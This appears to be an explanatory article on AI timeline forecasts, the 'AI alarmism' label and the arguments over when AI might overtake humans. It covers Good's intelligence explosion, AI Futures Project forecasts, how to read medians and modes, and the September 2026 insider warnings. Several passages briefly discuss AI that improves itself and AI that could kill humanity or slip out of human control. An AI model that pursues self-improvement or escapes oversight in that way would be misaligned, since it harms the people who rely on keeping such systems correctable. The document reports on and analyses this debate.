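# "AI alarmism" and whether AI will overtake humans before 2050

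## What is the dispute about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that can do what people need intelligence for, such as writing, proving theorems, diagnosing illness or programming. People have argued for decades about whether and when such systems will surpass humans. Some informed people now expect it within a few years, while others expect it to take decades or doubt that it will happen this century. Those who expect it soon think the others keep explaining away measurable progress. The others reply that test scores and company announcements are poor evidence about the world outside the test, and some call the early forecasters alarmists.

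The camps' forecasts are far apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast in November 2026 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term refers roughly to AI so capable that an AI company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the best human researchers working without AI. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, sees a 50% chance that remote work will be fully automated by 2045. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) himself gives a 50% chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world will arrive by 2038, and about a 10% chance that it will take more than a century.

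These are three different events, so differing definitions account for part of the distance, but not all of it. Ord also reproduces forecasts from 2023 in which Erdil and two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, answered the same question about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The middle years of their forecasts were still far apart.

### From Good to the autumn of 2026

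*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the source of the argument behind the early dates. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine would design better machines than people could, those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". People now mostly call it recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better.

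organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes Good's claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and later writers turned that condition into a subject of its own. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and sceptics can fairly point out that nobody did.

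Later writers were more careful about dates. In a short book chapter on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser (2012) argued only that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide readership. He defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, including scientific creativity and social skill, and argued that it could threaten human existence.

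In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT was released, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Critics answered that AI had missed promised milestones such as self-driving cars, and that companies profit when the public overrates their products. The statement gives no date, so a person could sign it without expecting AI to overtake humans before 2050.

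*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to dates with a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Many readers took the title as a prediction. The warnings became much more urgent in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September, Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported on a paper in which leading figures in the field said the world was not ready for an intelligence explosion. Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz were among those who wrote it, all in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) in *Researchers Call for State Control Before a Possible "Intelligence Explosion"*. They argued that years of progress might shrink into months, but that limits on computer hardware, the difficulty of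 automating the whole of research, and diminishing returns from research could prevent this.

On 5 November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published the findings of four of its researchers who had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that progress there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In the magazine Mother Jones's account of the mood that followed, Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, spoke of a "reasonable chance" of a world in which a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine called timescales that short an outlier even among the people who fear AI most, who mainly think in years. It also noted two weaknesses in the evidence. Anthropic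 had redacted the most important data from METR's report, and OpenAI, which used a similar measure on its own models and published richer data, found only a small speed-up.

By then the subject was being discussed outside specialist circles. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. Croxton (2026) then reported in the defence press on 19 November, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

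### How the systems work

The systems at issue are mostly large neural networks, which are very long calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is nonsense at first.

Developers then train the network on data, mostly text. They feed it a passage with the next word missing, and the network computes a probability for every word that might come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more probable. Specialised chips repeat this over trillions of words. The total amount of calculation is called compute, and it is the main expense. So far, bigger networks trained on more data with more compute have generally predicted better, and the better predictors have also been better at translating, answering questions and writing programs.

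Nobody writes those abilities in by hand. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast this with older software, which programmers wrote line by line and could read. Researchers still cannot fully explain how an ability to reason came out of next-word prediction. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane are right to add that a system's opacity is no proof that it is conscious or has a strategy of its own. But opacity does make forecasting harder, because developers have to build the next network to find out what it can do.

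The next stage is reinforcement learning. The network produces many attempts at a problem, and a program or a person scores each one, for example by checking whether code runs or whether the answer to an equation is correct. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best where checking is quick and reliable, which helps explain why AI has improved faster at mathematics and programming than at work whose quality takes months to judge.

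Finally, developers turn the trained network into an agent by connecting it to tools. The network outputs a command, such as searching the web, opening a file or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and feeds the result back to the network, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or fails. An agent can work for hours and change things in the world while nobody is watching, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to act on. This is why arguments about replacing workers, including AI researchers, are mostly about agents.

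Researchers use benchmarks to find out what a system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which allows systems to be compared with each other or with people. Benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this dispute, including METR's estimate for Anthropic, but they have known faults. Test questions leak into the training data. Once systems score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer shows which is better. Much paid work has no clear right answer, so it can't be scored cheaply. According to Mother Jones, critics who doubt an intelligence explosion also point out that the effects of AI are sometimes harder to find in data from real use.

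### How to read a forecast

A forecast such as "AGI by 2030" is hard to use because it doesn't specify the event or how probable the forecaster thinks it is. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary, and beating experts at set tasks falls far short of doing every job or running the world. A proper forecast specifies the event and divides 100% of the probability among the years in which it might happen and "later or never".

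Here is an invented one, made at the end of 2026:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% |
| 2029 | 10% | 28% |
| 2030 | 8% | 36% |
| 2031 | 6% | 42% |
| 2032 | 5% | 47% |
| 2033 | 4% | 51% |
| 2034–2050 | 29% in all, spread evenly | 80% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | |

This forecaster's most likely single year for the event (the mode) is 2028, but the forecaster also sees an 82% chance that it won't have happened by the end of that year. The chance reaches 50% by 2033, the median year. The mode is earlier than the median because the event can't happen before now but could happen much later, so the probability is concentrated in the early years and has a long tail.

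Real forecasts have this shape. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects that the obvious short summary, "four years", would suggest something like three to five years to nearly everyone.

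Confusing the two figures has already made a delay in the forecasts look longer than it was. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When they published new estimates, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the old 2027 with a date in the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to similar comparisons in other newspapers, which matched an old mode with a newer figure of another kind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

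Medians also move later simply because time passes without the event. Suppose 2028 ends without it, and the invented forecaster learns nothing else. She removes the 18% she had placed on 2027 and 2028 and scales up the rest. Her median moves from 2033 to 2038, which can look as if she has backed away from her forecast, but her probability for 2050 only falls from 80% to about 76%. That probability is a better guide to the 2050 question than headlines about slipping dates.

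Many forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect their automated researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which seems to exclude even more cases. To get an unconditional figure, the reader has to account for the excluded cases. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% if there is no slowdown and 10% if there is one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Repeating the 60% without its condition makes an event that the forecaster considers less likely than not seem probable.

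Small differences in probability can also sound like opposite opinions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with Lifland and colleagues and puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". One side can say "likely" and the other "unlikely" when their estimates are perhaps twenty points apart.

A scenario differs from a forecast of dates because it tells a detailed story about the future. Muehlhauser declined to tell such stories because the whole chain of events may be improbable even if each step is probable. *AI 2027* tells one and presents it as one of many possible futures. Events that depart from the story count against that particular path, but only weakly against the distribution of dates behind it.

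### Why 2050

The year 2050 is technically arbitrary, but it is close enough to matter personally, since someone aged thirty in 2026 will be fifty-four, and it lies near the middle of many forecasts from the 2010s. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite a survey in Bostrom's book in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are now known for very early dates, but the AI Futures Project's record of their past views puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at about 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's at about 2050 as late as July 2022.

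The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted as forecasts have changed. Ord cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant ten to twenty years, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next thirty. Today, many people with long timelines expect it in ten or twenty years. Kokotajlo's early-2026 median of 2030, Ord's 2038 and Erdil's 2045 refer to different milestones, but all fall before 2050.

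## What does "AI alarmism" mean?

Critics were accusing people of AI alarmism years before ChatGPT. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, shortlisted "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" for its annual Luddite Award, which mocks opponents of new technology (ITIF, 2015). Activists who oppose genetically improved food were also on the list. A month later the alarmists won with 27% of a public vote. ITIF (2016) named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among them, though the foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was personally a Luddite. In its announcement the foundation called the scenarios "sci-fi" but gave no argument that they were wrong. Atkinson mainly complained that the warnings frightened policymakers and the public and so endangered support for research.

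Ten years later, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers in Switzerland and Germany, made the opposite complaint. They use "alarmist" for inflated claims about what AI can do, and they object that such claims attract attention, political power and venture capital. Musk is one of their examples too, so the man accused in 2016 of scaring investors away from AI was accused in 2026 of drawing them in. Each complaint may have been right at the time, but the fact that someone has issued a warning isn't enough to establish either.

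Other writers prefer similar terms. In September 2026 the science writer Philip Ball wrote in Prospect of a "current panic", and the Canadian tech critic Paris Marx wrote of "sensationalist warnings". People who talk of an "AI panic" or a "technopanic" are comparing the fear to earlier public scares over new technology, and that comparison needs checking.

"Doomer" is vaguer than any of these. Some people apply it to anyone who takes a 5% chance of extinction seriously, which would include the heads of several AI companies. Others use it only for people who put the chance above 80%. In arguments about the climate it often means someone who has given up, which hardly anyone who worries about AI has done. People called doomers also object that the word turns an estimate they could revise into membership of a camp, which is harder to leave. The label also makes it easier to dismiss people without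 addressing their arguments.

People who use the word reply that a well-funded political campaign needs a short name and that its members haven't agreed on a better one. "AI pessimist" is too broad, because it would also cover the linguist Emily Bender, who harshly criticizes both AI and the extinction warnings. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, suggested labels that show roughly how likely a person thinks catastrophe is, but they haven't caught on. His labels are "AGI risk fractionalists" for people below 2%, "AGI-wary" for about 2% to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20% to 80% and "AGI-grim" for anything higher.

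### Three separate claims

People whom critics call AI alarmists usually predict that AI will overtake humans soon. They often also claim that this would be dangerous, possibly or probably catastrophic, and call for drastic action now. Critics tend to attack these views together, but people can hold any of them without the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%. Yet he denounces forecasting when superhuman AI will arrive and deliberately gives no dates, according to Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). An argument that AI will take until 2070 would therefore not refute his main claim. Ball, by contrast, regards the talk of extinction as a distraction, but he takes the present risks of AI seriously, including lost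 jobs and the power of the companies, and sides with the people who have wanted regulation for years.

People can also make the forecast without alarm. Nvidia's chief executive declared that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI unveiled its model Astra, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Someone can believe that without thinking AGI is dangerous or wanting anyone to slow down.

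The heads of the AI companies are an awkward case because several of them make the forecast and admit the danger while continuing to build. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns of AI's dangers while insisting on the need to push forward. Such leaders usually object to stopping alone, rather than to drastic action itself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes the companies as going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). Wanting everyone to slow down while refusing to go first is consistent, though not necessarily admirable.

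In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) uses the term "superintelligence perspective" for three expectations: recursive self-improvement will take off within a few years, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will then change radically within a very short time, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade.

The three expectations are forecasts and don't cover danger or policy, so a person could accept all three and be delighted. Williams's division is useful because the forecast can fail at different points. AI might automate research without quickly producing superintelligence, or superintelligence might arrive but take decades to change how people live.

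Williams also separates the direction of change from its speed and scale. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments show at most that progress will be slower, patchier and less dramatic than the enthusiasts expect. If he is right, much of the disagreement over alarmism is about pace, and a forecast that AI will overtake humans "within a few years" can miss its date and still come true two decades before 2050.

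### A test case from September 2026

A warning can be alarmist because it gives a higher probability than the evidence supports, because its tone is more urgent than that probability justifies, or because the person giving it has a motive other than the truth, such as publicity. It can have one of these faults without the others, so a calm and sincere forecaster can still be badly overconfident, and someone seeking publicity can still be right.

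On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views two days later.

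Researchers had left AI companies with warnings before, but this time colleagues who still worked in the industry publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend, replied that Coxon was correct about what the people building AI believed. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher there, said that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

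Coxon's main statement and Hubinger's need different kinds of evidence. Coxon was reporting a belief held by "the people building AI". Hubinger and Marks confirmed it, and Axios had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly worried. This evidence supports Coxon's statement if "the people building AI" means many of them, not all.

Hubinger gave a probability for extinction itself, and there is no record of past cases to check it against. Alex Kantrowitz, in his newsletter Big Technology, calls such figures guesswork and thinks the percentage only makes them look mathematical. He is right that they don't come from measurement, and the wide range of estimates supports this. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, while Yudkowsky puts it above 95%. But the same objection applies to low estimates,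 since someone who rejects 10% because nobody can measure the risk has no measurement to support 0.1% either.

Part of Hubinger's estimate can be checked against evidence, though. If the danger comes from superintelligence, it can't kill everyone within ten years unless someone builds it in that time. If the chance of that is 50%, an overall risk of 10% implies a 20% chance that superintelligence, once built, would kill everyone in the time left. If the chance of building it is only 15%, the same overall risk implies about a 67% chance. Anyone who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2036 below 10% has to reject Hubinger's estimate, however dangerous they think superintelligence would be. His widely quoted post gave the overall risk without the two probabilities behind it, so the figure is unsupported, which is a weaker criticism than calling it too high.

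If Hubinger believes his figure of one in ten, he has no reason to sound calm, since a council would close a bridge on far smaller odds of collapse. Coxon is easier to fault, because he put "could" next to a date, which makes it sound like a forecast even though the word fits any probability above zero. He also wrote that "no other human activity" was as dangerous, but showing that would take a careful comparison with nuclear weapons.

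Some of the excess came from how other people combined and retold the posts. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's. Combining the two gives "more than 10% by 2030", which neither man wrote. Axios opened its report with a warning that AI could destroy humans this decade, but said further down that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat. Cal Newport, who found the insiders' replies more shocking than the resignation, presented a forecast as a threat in his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

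Coxon does not appear to have spoken out for financial gain. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, neither of which would obviously enrich OpenAI's shareholders. Kantrowitz notes that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this incentive doesn't invalidate the warnings. Coxon's account of the companies was also more measured than the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

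The insiders' sincerity is weaker evidence for their claims than much of the coverage implied. Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where the insiders' beliefs came from and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. Insiders do know things that outsiders don't, since they see models before release, but training networks doesn't teach them how governments, armies and markets would react to superintelligence. People who already expect AI to become immensely powerful are also presumably more likely to apply for these jobs, so agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than the same agreement among randomly chosen people.

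### Are the warnings marketing?

Coxon insisted that his post was "not a marketing stunt" because the charge that such warnings are marketing was already familiar. O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it. If these executives are building humanity's last invention, he argues, investors may stop asking about ordinary profits. Meanwhile, the public forgets the people AI already affects, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. Ball adds that boosters and doomers are less different than they seem, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. Marx argues that the industry isn't the most trustworthy source on where its own technology is going.

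Kantrowitz replies, "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." After the September posts, politicians called for hearings and pauses. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed fast growth to justify their valuations, so a pause on new data centres would hurt them.

That is a good answer to the idea that warnings sell chatbots, but a weaker one to another charge Axios reports, that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation because it would favour them over everyone else. A company can dislike a pause and still welcome a licensing scheme that its smaller rivals can't afford. So it helps to look at what each person is asking for. A chief executive's call for unspecified "regulation" deserves more suspicion than Coxon's proposed temporary ban, which would deprive the companies of the progress their investors are paying for.

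The timing also makes it less likely that the warnings are a sales campaign. Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and OpenAI had nothing to sell when ITIF gave its award. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky's warnings that superintelligence was close inspired Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to create AI companies. If so, the belief came before the companies and is more likely to be sincere, though sincere belief has also turned out to be very useful for raising money.

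O'Sullivan and Ball have a stronger case when they say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Bareis and his colleagues offer some support. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to substantiate them. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of the large technology companies. They ran their search in September 2024, so the review can't cover the systems or arguments of the past two years. More importantly, how to divide attention between present and future harms is a question about priorities. A sensible government might devote most of its effort to present harms such as surveillance and fraud even if it expected AI to overtake humans by 2040.

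The accusation that AI forecasts are marketing is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell. It can't show that a forecast is wrong, because companies sometimes profit from saying true things.

### Earlier predictions of doom

Landau-Taylor treats fear of AI as the latest in a long line of fears that technology would destroy civilisation. He finds no such popular fear until after the First World War, and hardly a decade without one since. After 1945 people feared that nuclear bombs would end civilisation, at first by blast, then by radiation and then, in the 1980s, by a "nuclear winter" of smoke blocking out the sun. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned of mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added warnings of exhausted resources and runaway pollution, and people later feared that global warming would make the planet uninhabitable.

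Landau-Taylor sees the same sequence each time. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe this happening within a decade or two, and journalists and activists repeat the description without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years, then loses interest. He thinks the mistake is to assume that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

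People inside the AI risk community have noticed the pattern too. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay that suggests a date when worried readers might reconsider, describes parents who had been warned that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. They responded "This again" to every later scare, from overpopulation to the supposed end of the Mayan calendar in 2012.

This record shows that popular belief in a coming catastrophe, even with distinguished scientists behind it, is poor evidence that the catastrophe is close. A warning about AI therefore needs more than eminent signatures. The best example is Ehrlich's prediction of famine. The date he gave passed, and food became more plentiful.

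Several of the other cases are weaker. No large nuclear war has taken place, so nobody knows what one would do to civilisation. Landau-Taylor's criticism of the computer models of nuclear winter is fair, but civilisation's survival without such a war is no evidence against them. The warnings about pollution look like false alarms now because people acted to remove the danger. By his own account, most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

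If an earlier prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it, so any list of such predictions contains only failures, whether the risks were tiny or large. This doesn't excuse the failed predictions of famine or flooded cities, because people would have survived those disasters and remembered them.

Even taken at face value, a handful of failures can't support a very small probability. A standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes so far and *n* the number of trials. If nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming count as five trials without a success, the rule gives 1/7, or about 14%. That is higher than the 10% threshold in Hubinger's estimate. The real risk shouldn't be taken to be 14%, because the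 rule assumes an even chance before the first trial, which is far too high for the end of the world. But anyone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a thousand must be relying on something besides the five failures.

The comparison is least informative about the forecast itself. Bombs, factories and growing populations already existed when people predicted disaster from them, and those people were wrong about the consequences. Nobody has yet built AI that surpasses humans across the board. Whether anyone will is an engineering question, and Ehrlich's mistakes have no bearing on it. Earlier forecasts about AI are a much better comparison. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the middle of the last century, and Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was one such promise. Those failures are a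 reason to distrust confident early dates, but they can't show that every later date will fail too. Landau-Taylor himself concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged on its technical merits.

### A working definition

From here on, "AI alarmism" is a label, usually critical, for warnings about AI that the person using the label thinks exceed the evidence. Applying it fairly requires saying whether the forecast, the claim of danger or the call for urgent action is excessive. The neutral term "AI risk advocate" refers to someone who argues publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The question about 2050 concerns only the forecast. On that question, an AI risk advocate is alarmist if they give a higher probability of AI overtaking humans by then than the evidence supports, regardless of how frightening the prospect is or who stands to profit from it.

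## When do AI risk advocates expect AI to overtake humans?

AI risk advocates have given dates ranging from next year to the middle of the century, and several have revised their forecasts more than once. The dates also refer to different events. For example, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

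Kokotajlo and Lifland use the AI Futures Project's milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace the company's human researchers too. Kokotajlo and Lifland use "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

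Single dates in the table are medians.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| December 2021 | Yudkowsky | AGI | No year, but "well before 2050" |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| May 2023 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | "5 to 20 years" |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | TED-AI | 2028; 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | TED-AI | End of 2029; 2033 |
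| November 2025 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | TED-AI | 2030; 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | TED-AI | December 2030; January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI does most software engineering from start to finish | 6 to 12 months |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2028; mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Automated Coder | November 2027; January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 for both, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
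| November 2026 | Christiano | Superintelligence | About a 1 in 3 chance within a year, without a slowdown |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's figures come from the AI Futures Project's record of their past views and its later updates, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Amodei's prediction, which he made at Davos according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), is about a much narrower event than AGI.

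Yudkowsky's entry comes from an essay attacking Cotra's method. He thought naming particular years was harmful, and conceded only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He gave his new range "without much confidence", and said he was worried now because nobody really knows.

### The November 2026 update

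On 10 November Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

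The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress there was 1.7 times as fast with AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then projected the date in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Several of the calculations rely on data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The group also published in a hurry because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

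Mowshowitz agrees that the forecast dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even if nobody slowed down. He worries that people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration that METR found.

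Christiano gave his estimate in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he said his most obvious forecasting mistake had been to expect slower progress. His estimate of one in three still means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within a year. Cotra, who now works at METR, told readers that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, as Mother Jones reported, but she was describing the result of one extrapolation, not her own forecast.

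### What the title of *AI 2027* meant

Not all AI risk advocates expect AGI within a few years, though critics often describe them that way and *AI 2027* did a lot to create that impression. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but co-author Eli Lifland's median at the time was 2031. His median for a superhuman coder, which would come earlier, was 2030.

The *AI 2027* team says it stressed its uncertainty several times. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, subtitled Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But readers had good reason to be confused, because anyone who read only the story would have missed the forecasts behind its date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that this support was in an appendix, which he called thoughtful but hidden. Only one of the appendix's three forecasts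 for superhuman coding gave a 50% chance by 2027, and all three allowed for a date after 2050.

Lifland was still fairly relaxed about the distinction in August 2026. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he said the authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely on the important points, and that "we could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode. The difference hardly matters for a story, but many people took the title as a forecast, and Lifland's date moves by four years depending on which measure is used.

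Other advocates expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI research to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031. His median estimate for when AI would beat humans at any given job was around 2033. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had given Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

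The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that his median for AGI was 2029 and that he saw an 80% to 90% chance of it within a decade, leaving at least a 10% chance that it would take longer. Lifland's forecast in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was much wider. He gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. His colleague Brendan Halstead's range ran from January 2027 to January 2050. Both ranges cover only the automation of programming and assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

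It was wrong to say in 2025 that all advocates expected AGI within a few years. That claim is much closer to the truth now, at least for the best-known forecasters. Lifland has joined Kokotajlo in expecting automated research in 2027, and Mowshowitz would be surprised to wait beyond 2028. But they are still far from certain about TED-AI. At the low end of their range, Lifland and colleagues think there is a 65% chance it won't arrive before 2028.

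### Have the dates kept receding?

Critics usually complain that forecasters move the predicted date later whenever it gets close. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later for about a year, from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and then to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026.

Before that, both men's dates had been moving earlier for years. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, a rough reconstruction from the 30% chance he had given for 2040. By late 2020 he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, and by the end of 2022 his median for AGI was 2027. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He explains that he had given early dates less weight because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety.

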